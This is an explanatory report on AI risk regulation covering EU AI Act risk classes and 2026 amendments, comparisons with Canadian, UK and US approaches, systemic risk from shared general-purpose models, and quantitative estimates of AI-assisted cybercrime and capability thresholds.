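ALARP still applies under the British figures. Between the upper limit and one in a million, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a regulator applied the same scheme to the dosing software from the earlier example, which kills one patient in 20,000 a year, its provider couldn't stop reducing the risk merely because it was below one in 10,000.

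Some AI systems have a similar baseline. Hospitals can measure how many tumours radiologists miss without software, and a regulator could require the software and radiologist together to miss fewer. It is harder to show that a system meets a very low limit. By the 3/n rule, testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a failure to support a rate of one failure per billion hours. Aircraft engineers avoid the need for such long tests by combining independent parts. If three parts each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Three copies of the same neural network don't offer this protection, because they will all miss the same tumour. For software errors, aviation regulators require stricter development and checking as the possible consequences become more severe, rather than applying the one-in-a-billion figure, much as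 ISO 26262 does for cars.

Regulators can also set a numerical limit for unequal treatment. Since 1978, US agencies have used a rule of thumb for hiring: the selection rate for any racial, ethnic or sex group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the same test were applied to age, the town council's software would fail, because it shortlists 20% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones. Software that shortlisted 16% of the older group would pass, although 24 fewer of the 600 older applicants would get an interview each year than if they were shortlisted at the younger group's rate. The agencies use the test to decide which cases to examine more closely, so passing it doesn't make a difference in treatment lawful.

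## Sorting AI systems into risk classes across sectors

Article 9 requires providers to judge residual risk only for high-risk AI systems. The legislature largely decided in advance which systems are high-risk by assessing whole categories, some defined by the product a system belongs to and others by its use. The same language model can therefore be high-risk in one product and almost unregulated in another.

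### Regulated products and listed uses

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before it goes on sale. Annex I lists laws on toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among others, but names no AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the AI Act builds on the risk classification in sector law without changing it. If a product is dangerous enough that sector law requires an outside check, an AI system that matters for its safety is also high-risk.

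Article 6(2) covers high-risk uses, which Annex III lists under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. Under essential services, for example, the list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not car insurance.

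A provider can take a listed system out of the class under Article 6(3) if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
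- It only prepares for an assessment.

Software that converts CVs into a common format probably qualifies for the exemption because it performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work, so software that ranks applicants doesn't qualify.

The provider applies the exemption itself, documents its reasoning and registers the system in an EU database. The entry originally had to briefly summarize the provider's grounds, but the 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, deleted that requirement. The public can still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks its system meets that condition. Authorities can demand the full documentation and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

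### Changing the list

Article 7 lets the Commission change Annex III without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can add a use only if it belongs to one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already on the list. It could therefore add car insurance, which arguably falls under essential services. Companion chatbots belong to none of the areas, so adding them would probably require the legislature to amend the Act.

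The Commission has to consider 11 criteria, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether people can opt out, how easily someone can reverse the outcome, and what protection existing law offers. For car insurance, these criteria conflict. Drivers can't opt out, because the law requires them to be insured, and someone charged too much can lose a job that depends on driving. But a driver can often switch to another insurer, and EU law already forbids insurers to set different prices for men and women. The Act doesn't weight the criteria, so the Commission could defend either decision.

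To remove a use from the list, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Act also provides for a yearly review of the list.

### What counts as a safety component

The 2026 amendments left the listed uses alone but narrowed the product route. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition of "safety component" was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new definition, a component qualifies in either of two ways:

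- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems that companies use solely for convenience, user assistance, efficiency or quality control, and not for safety. The next paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A provider can therefore avoid having a safety purpose by describing its system as a convenience, but that description doesn't exclude the system if its failure would be dangerous.

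The European Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the final wording, show how this works for household gas appliances. An AI system that makes combustion more efficient has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A system that learns when a family wants the heating on is not a safety component if its mistakes lead only to a cold house or a higher bill. Software that times the closing of lift doors may also be meant to save time rather than to protect people, but it can injure someone if it fails to detect them.

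Under the guidelines, the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, and the system's failure modes and their effects are key evidence. Analysts study similar evidence in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The legislature has thus assessed gas appliances as a category in advance, but the provider must still analyse its own product to find out whether the AI system inside it is high-risk. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

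### One language model in four products

Suppose companies build four products on one general-purpose language model, which is subject to separate rules. The table shows how the amended Act treats each product. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has designated to check products.

| Product | Class | Sector law | Who assesses it before release | High-risk rules apply from |
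|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that suggests diagnoses from patients' notes | High-risk, as a regulated product | Medical Device Regulation | A notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that ranks job applicants | High-risk, as a listed use | No product law; equality and data protection law govern its use | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| A bank's credit scoring | High-risk, as a listed use | Banking and consumer credit law | The provider, which may be the bank | 2 December 2027 |
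| A talking toy | High-risk if a failure of the model would endanger a child | Toy safety law | The manufacturer or a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The diagnosis software is itself a medical device. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs assessment by a notified body under EU medical device law, so it meets both conditions of Article 6(1). That body also checks the software against the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. If a hospital used the model only to type up consultations, the software probably wouldn't be a medical device, and it wouldn't be high-risk either.

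The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV sorting as an example of a high-risk use, but no outside body has to check the applicant-ranking software before its release. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need a notified body. Providers of all the others assess their own compliance. A high-risk classification therefore requires independent inspection for many medical devices but only self-assessment for systems used in recruitment, education and credit.

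A bank that builds its own credit scoring system is the provider, while one that buys a finished system is usually the deployer. Banks can meet most of the AI Act's quality management duties by following the governance rules in financial law, but they still need the risk management system that Article 9 requires. If a bank uses the same system to detect fraud, that use isn't high-risk, because Annex III excludes it from the entry on credit scoring.

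The toy is the hardest to classify. Its conversation is meant for play, so the model has no safety purpose, and its classification depends on what happens when it fails. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that merely recommends music in a connected toy isn't a safety component. A model that tells a five-year-old how to light a match is more dangerous, and tests by the US PIRG Education Fund showed that this can happen. But the manufacturer could argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the answer was accurate and the model responded as language models do. The guidelines count "incorrect outputs" as malfunctions, which doesn't clearly cover a correct answer given to the wrong person. Unless authorities judge the answer against what a toy for small children is supposed to do, the toy could fall outside the class because its dangerous answers are accurate.

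The toy must also meet the condition about third-party assessment. Toy law lets some manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements. According to the draft guidelines, this option doesn't take a toy out of the high-risk class. Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer may assess its own toy only if it has also followed harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the toy recognised a child's emotions from their voice, it would be high-risk as a listed use from December 2027, whether or not the model was a safety component.

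The four products may also have different supervisors. Under the amendments, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If one company made the model and all four products, the AI Office would supervise the applicant-ranking and credit-scoring software, while national authorities would remain responsible for the medical device and the toy. If the bank provided its own scoring system, a financial supervisor would normally supervise it. Four authorities could then have to deal with the same fault in the model, each seeing only the harm in its own sector.

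### When a general chatbot becomes high-risk

A provider that sells a general chatbot has to exclude high-risk uses consistently to keep it out of the high-risk class, even if the provider doesn't have those uses in mind. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote such uses.

If the provider consistently excludes recruitment, a company that turns the chatbot into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess a system it didn't build. The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the chatbot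 out of the high-risk class can therefore leave the new provider without the evidence it needs to estimate probabilities. A separate rule requires suppliers of models and components to agree in writing on the information they will provide, but it helps only if the two companies have a supply relationship.

### Overlap with sector law

A manufacturer of medical software must satisfy two laws that both require risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after release. The AI Act already lets companies combine these procedures, and the 2026 amendments go further.

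The biggest change in the amendments was to move machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, while products in Section B follow their own sector law, which has to take those requirements into account. The reason for the move, quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, is that applying machinery law and the AI Act together might lead to overlaps. The Commission now has to write corresponding AI requirements into machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. An AI system that stops a factory robot when someone comes near will still need safeguards, but its manufacturer will find the requirements in one law.

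Medical devices and toys remain in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the AI Act's requirements it will limit for such products because sector law already gives equal or better protection. Comparing the protections will be easier for safety than for rights. Medical device law has detailed rules on testing whether software misses tumours, but it wasn't written to protect patients from discrimination. If the Commission compared only the two laws' risk management procedures, it could conclude that they were equivalent even though they cover different harms.

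### Dates and standards

The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on the amendments on 16 June 2026. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists 8 July as the signature date and 24 July as the publication date. The amendments entered into force on 27 July.

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could therefore release recruitment software in November 2027 and sell the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For software built on a language model, the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

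The postponement gave the standards bodies more time. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have completed one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, which Digital Policy Alert records as taking effect on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning the company's procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its AI systems.

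A provider that follows EN 18286 is not presumed to have assessed its risks properly under Article 9. That presumption would have to come from prEN 18228, which is still a draft. No toy manufacturer can yet use harmonised standards to avoid a notified body either, because none of the published ones covers the requirements for the AI system itself. According to the Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the responsible committee's programme has 18 published standards and 35 under development, but most of the published ones don't support the AI Act directly.

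The way these standards are written has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to make sure the standards bodies work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Objections to fixed categories

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, written before the 2026 amendments, the legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that the Act falls short of its own principle of matching the rules to the risk. Ebers makes four main objections.

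The categories are fixed, so they include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Software that ranks applicants for a summer job is in the same class as software that ranks surgeons. Article 6(3) can exempt a few harmless systems, but nothing in the Act lets an authority add a single dangerous product to the class. An authority can still act against an unlisted chatbot that proves dangerous, for example under general product safety law, but by then people are already using it, and its provider never had to carry out an assessment under Article 9.

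Ebers also finds that the legislature had little empirical evidence for its choices. This may be slow to improve, because the Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems. From these reports, the Commission will learn how often recruitment software causes harm, but little about companion chatbots and other uses that are not already listed. To review the list properly, it will need other evidence, such as consumer complaints, court cases and research.

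Under Article 7 of the Act, the Commission considers the benefits of a use, and how likely they are, when deciding whether to add it to the list. Benefits don't count when a provider classifies its own product, so a diagnostic system that saves many lives is in the same class as one that saves none. That seems reasonable if the class only determines which checks a product needs, since the benefits of a medical device are hard to confirm without checking it. The objection that the Act ignores benefits is stronger when applied to Article 9, where the provider decides whether to release the product.

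The legislature took double regulation more seriously than any other objection. The amendments remove much of the overlap for machinery and may reduce it for other products, depending on what the Commission decides in 2027. They do little to reduce it for banks, because credit scoring is a listed use and the new power to limit the AI Act's requirements covers only regulated products.

### The case for fixed categories

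Fixed categories are predictable. A company that plans to build recruitment software knows before it writes any code that the product will be classed as high-risk, and can budget for testing and documentation. If the class depended on a measured probability of harm, the company would learn the product's class only after building and testing it, and might have to start again.

Precise rules can also be cheaper than standards applied case by case. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that a rule costs more to write but less to follow, so it saves money when many similar cases arise. Suppose a legislature spends €5 million studying recruitment software to set its risk class, and 1,000 providers would otherwise each spend €20,000 working out the class themselves. The rule saves €15 million, but it also puts some unusual products in the wrong class, so it is worthwhile only if those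 mistakes cost less than that.

Categories are also harder to manipulate than risk estimates. "Risk hacking", as Gasiola and colleagues call it, can lower an estimate of risk, but it can't change whether a provider's software ranks job applicants. The provider can still describe the software's purpose misleadingly, but an authority can check that description against the advertising and what customers do much more easily than it can check an estimate of a rare harm.

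These advantages are strongest where the class depends on the use alone. They are weaker for the Article 6(3) exemption and for safety components, where the provider assesses its own product and benefits from finding little risk. Classifying more systems product by product, as Ebers's first objection suggests, would make the classes more accurate but would also leave more assessments to providers with an interest in the result.

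### How clear the categories are

Categories are predictable only if people can tell which one a system belongs to. Two German studies tested this on drafts of the Act. In 2023 the appliedAI initiative classified 106 AI systems that companies use. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Many of the unclear cases involved employment, critical infrastructure or product safety.

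Marc Hauer and colleagues, also in 2023, had computer scientists and lawyers classify AI products and projects from a German database. They estimated that the Act would regulate about 30% of them, and found that it was often unclear whether a provision applied. They warned that the database wasn't representative.

Both studies predate Article 6(3), the narrower definition of a safety component, and the Commission's guidelines, so the share of unclear cases may have changed. They also measured how often experts were unsure, not how often they disagreed. Two companies could each be certain about the same system and put it in different classes. To measure consistency, researchers would have to give several providers and authorities the same product descriptions, such as one of the talking toy, and compare how they classify them independently.

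### Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States

Other governments have divided the work of classification differently.

| Approach | Who sets the level of risk | Can safeguards lower it? | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The legislature, by category | Not for listed uses, unless they bring the system within Article 6(3) | Providers and deployers in all sectors |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | The department, by answering a questionnaire | Yes, by a fixed percentage | Federal departments |
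| UK approach | Each regulator, under its own laws | Depends on the sector | Companies that each regulator oversees |
| NIST framework | The organisation itself | Yes | Nobody, as it is voluntary |

Canada's federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. The questionnaire awards points for features that increase risk, such as serious or irreversible effects on people, and separately for safeguards, such as consultation and data-quality checks. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, it deducts 15% from the risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum risk points, places the system in one of four levels: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

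Suppose a department wants to use the applicant-ranking software and scores 54% of the risk points, which is Level III. With 80% of the points for safeguards, its score becomes:

54% × (1 − 0.15) = 45.9%

This is Level II, but with 79% of the points for safeguards, the system would get no deduction and stay at Level III. A human must make the final decision at Level III, while a Level II system may decide without direct human involvement. One extra point for documentation could therefore remove the person who might have noticed that the software was marking down parents returning from leave.

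The questionnaire takes more account of a system's details than Annex III does, and departments get credit for adding safeguards. But the department fills it in itself and knows how the answers affect the score. Because the points are added up, several minor features can also count for as much as one grave effect on people's rights. Departments have to publish their results, which lets outsiders challenge the answers. The method doesn't apply to private companies. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems in the private sector lapsed when Canada's Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

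In a 2023 white paper, the United Kingdom government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, within their own sectors, instead of creating a general list of high-risk uses. The medicines regulator would deal with the diagnosis software, the Financial Conduct Authority with the bank's credit scoring, and product safety authorities with the toy. This avoids most double regulation, and each regulator knows its sector well. The approach is weakest in recruitment, which has no regulator of its own. The data protection and equality regulators can both investigate the ranking software, but neither has to approve it or check a risk assessment before employers use it.

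In the United States, NIST's framework leaves each organisation to classify its own AI systems. It groups risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) but does not define risk classes or prescribe a tolerable level of risk. Two companies could therefore follow it carefully and still disagree on whether the same ranking software is a high or low priority.

The framework can still have legal effects when a law refers to it. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. The EU will require documentation before the ranking software goes on sale, and a company that also sells it in Texas could use much of the same documentation to defend itself there if something goes wrong.

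## General-purpose models and harms that cross sectors

Safety Gate assessors, medical device manufacturers and providers under Article 9 all assess one product at a time. If a bank's customer service, a hospital's triage software and a talking toy run on the same language model, no assessor has to consider what happens if the model fails in all three at once. The AI Act leaves that risk to separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply to the company that develops the model.

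### One fault in 1,000 products

Suppose 1,000 products each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one fails each year, whether they run on separate models or all share one. But if one fault can affect every product, many can fail at once.

| | 1,000 independent products | One model, where any fault affects every product |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
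| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Someone assessing a single product would record the same 0.1% annual chance of failure whether the products are independent or share a model. The total harm can differ because people cope with one failure more easily than with many at once. If one hospital's triage software fails, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, but not if the software fails at 1,000 hospitals together. Suppose a product failing alone causes 1 unit of harm, but each failure causes 10 when all 1,000 fail together. Expected harm is then about 1 unit a year for the independent products and 0.001 × 1,000 × 10 = 10 units for those that share a model.

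In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. Similarly, a developer that replaces an AI model on its own servers changes every product built on it at once. This also has an advantage, because one correction repairs all of them.

Buying models from different developers gives less protection against shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

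In the town council example, about 35% of older applicants who apply for ten jobs get no interview if the employers' programs decide independently. If all ten programs make the same decision about each person, 90% get none. Each employer's shortlisting rate is the same in both cases, so no employer could discover the difference by testing its own software.

### Harms that no single product causes

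Some harms occur even when no product is faulty. A criminal might write a deceptive email with one chatbot, adapt malware with a coding assistant and negotiate the ransom through a translation app. Each provider would see only its own part of the crime, in a request that looks legitimate.

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that the misuse of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. An assessor may therefore know that a harm is real but lack data on both its likelihood and its severity, which together define risk. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set out research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, report that misuse has grown steeply and that new models have abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities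 found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding vulnerabilities helps people fix them as well as exploit them, so this increase is better evidence of greater capability than of greater harm.

Other effects build up across products that work as intended. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser offered story ideas from a language model to some of about 300 writers. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly, but those stories were also more alike. An assessment of the writing tool would record the benefit to each user and miss the loss of variety. More serious effects, such as a narrower range of news or a shrinking number of jobs, could develop in the same way. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

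### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products built on it.

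Because capabilities are hard to compare, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train it. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years for this. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account how many businesses use it.

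The Act ties systemic risk to advanced capabilities, which leaves a gap. A cheap model without such capabilities could run in all 1,000 products, and a single fault in it could make them fail together. Its developer would have no duty to assess the risk of a common failure unless the Commission designated the model because of its reach.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into steps. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. Its chapter on safety and security asks them to:

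1. Write a framework for managing systemic risk and keep it up to date.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. The list always includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, and the developer must also look for others.
3. Analyse each risk by evaluating the model, building scenarios, and estimating the probability and severity of harm.
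4. Compare the results with acceptance criteria set in advance, with a safety margin.
5. Add safeguards, and hold the model back if the risk is still unacceptable.
6. Report to the Commission's AI Office by the time of release, then monitor the model and report serious incidents.

This is the product-safety procedure applied to a model. The developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk, as under the draft standard prEN 18228. But the Code also lets developers define their acceptance criteria as tiers of capability, and adding estimates of the actual risk is optional. So although a developer must estimate probability and severity in step 3, it may base the decision in step 4 mainly on what the model can do.

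### A technology or a risk?

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers criticizes the Act's rules for general-purpose models for regulating a technology rather than a risk. The Act classifies other AI systems largely by their use, but the duties for general-purpose models begin before anyone knows who will use the model or for what.

The computing-power threshold is especially open to this criticism. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations may be as dangerous as one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵. The computing power used in training is also becoming a less reliable indicator of capability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. That additional computing power doesn't count towards the threshold.

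Supporters of the rules can reply that the threshold only selects which companies must assess their models. It doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, just as classifying recruitment tools as "high-risk" doesn't establish whether a particular tool discriminates. Before training starts, developers know roughly how much computing power they will use, but they learn a model's capabilities from tests and its harms mostly after release. The developer is also often the only company able to find and correct a fault that 1,000 products share. And if a criminal combines several products, no downstream provider can assess the result.

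Model-level duties are justified because nobody would otherwise be responsible for assessing some risks. This argument gives much weaker support to the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations used in training. The European Commission can amend the threshold, and will probably have to rely more on capability tests as training compute explains less of what models can do.

### Why a capability score is only an input

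Tests of capability measure something closer to danger than computing power does, but as Touzet and colleagues point out, their scores are only inputs to a risk estimate. A simple formula shows where they fit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. A test of hacking skill mainly provides evidence about P. If two models score equally well on it, but one is open to the public and the other only to vetted security firms, N could easily be a thousand times larger for the first. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, likewise conclude that risk depends on more than the model itself, since the same behaviour can do more harm to one group of users than to another.

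A model's test score can also fail to measure the skill that matters for a particular harm. Phishing relies more on persuasive text than on breaking encryption, so a model that fails every hacking test could still increase the number of phishing victims.

### From a ransomware gang to a yearly loss

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly harm from one kind of ransomware attack, with and without AI. In the scenario, a gang of about ten people exploits a flaw in internet-connected software at a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts its systems, and threatens to publish the data unless the company pays.

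The researchers estimated the factors without AI from police reports, security firms' surveys and their own reasoning.

| Factor | Basis | Best estimate | Range (5% to 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | About 700 criminal groups and individuals, narrowed down by size, target and method | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | Staff time suggests 150, past successes 350, and the need for regular income 400 | 200 | 75 to 500 |
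| Chance of success | The chances of the separate steps, multiplied | 6.4% | Given only for single steps, such as 50% to 80% for moving through the network |
| Harm per success | $165,000 in ransom, averaged over companies that pay and those that don't, and $650,000 for recovery | About $0.8 million | $50,000 to $400,000 in ransom, and $0.3 million to $1.5 million for recovery |

Multiplying the best estimates gives:

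10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The first row shows how rough the inputs are. The researchers assumed that about 200 of the 700 groups and individuals are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attack companies in this range, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten gangs. As a check, they scaled up their estimated ransoms to all 700 and got $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated harm, so the check does little to confirm the rest.

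Separating the steps also shows where a new capability would matter. Without AI, a gang that reaches the step of gathering the company's files succeeds at it 90% of the time. An AI system that gathered files perfectly would raise the overall chance of success by only a ninth, while doubling the chance at a step where most attempts fail would double the overall chance.

### What nine experts and a language model added

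Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by linking each factor to one of two hacking tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test, then asked experts what value each factor would take if criminals had an AI system that could solve tasks up to each level of difficulty.

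Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The group then discussed its disagreements, and everyone estimated again. The procedure didn't remove every mistake. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

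The researchers turned each answer into a probability distribution and combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many rounds, they drew a random value for every factor from one expert's distributions and multiplied the values. Using a single expert per round meant that if someone was pessimistic about several factors, those estimates stayed together.

Nine experts couldn't do this for all nine scenarios in the study. The researchers therefore also prompted a language model to answer as five different specialists, and tried this on the ransomware scenario as well. The simulated experts' answers gave these yearly losses:

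| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves all the tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million isn't comparable to the $102 million without AI, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The earlier figure is the product of best guesses, while the later one is the peak of a lopsided distribution in which a few very high values pull up the average. The top 5% of outcomes alone add at least $87 million to that average.

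The 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th, and even this range may be too narrow. The human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Nobody can say which group was closer, because no data connect scores on these tests to crimes. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of 2025 lowered the risk, partly because their ranges were narrower than those in the estimates without AI and so cut off the high values.

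Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They left out improvements in companies' defences and assumed that criminals can get around developers' safeguards, so the calculation may overstate the harm. Their estimate is still more useful than a test score alone, because a critic can dispute the ten gangs or the 6.4% separately. So far, there are few other estimates to compare it with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts this work among the few publications that the field's methods are based on.

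### What a proposed threshold rests on

Developers mostly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and each developer words them differently. Anterola and colleagues wanted a common minimum based on expected harm. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion. About 73% of the increase would come from crimes that need little skill, such as phishing.

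The result depends heavily on inputs that the researchers chose. The $500 billion figure alone has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the added harm could range from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI that helps defenders, although banks and email providers use such tools against the low-skill crimes that make up most of the total.

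The researchers compare the $67.9 billion with the $1 billion of damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law on advanced AI. The law's figure applies to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up largely of small crimes. To bring that total below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them.

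Under the proposed threshold, a developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network from start to finish. The simulated network, called The Last Ones, comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anterola and colleagues chose this point because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and because a cutoff between no completions and some is harder to dispute than one set at a particular percentage. They say the threshold would stand even if these dollar estimates of harm changed.

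An outside tester can check such a threshold, which is an advantage over phrases like "severe harm". But whether the tester sees any successes depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row and an 8% chance of failing 50 times in a row. To avoid relying on one lucky run, the proposal would trigger safeguards when the lower confidence bound on the success rate is above zero. But a single success always puts that bound above zero, so one lucky run would still be enough. The researchers want the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed in advance, which at least stops a developer from choosing them to suit its model.

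For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can supply information. They reveal little about the practical work of producing and spreading a pathogen, where an attacker may be most likely to fail.

### How developers' own frameworks score

The Code of Practice relies on developers' safety frameworks, and California requires large developers to publish theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

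All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, which is the second half of step 2 in the Code. Seven had not committed to an internal audit. Several measured their models' risk against that of competitors' models, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking any promise.

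These scores are based on documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. The evaluators also had a stake in the criteria, which came from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of the evaluators. The finding about vague thresholds depends less on those criteria, because anyone can read the wording. Vague thresholds also matter legally, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework but not for falling short of a common minimum. A developer that promises little therefore faces less risk of a fine.

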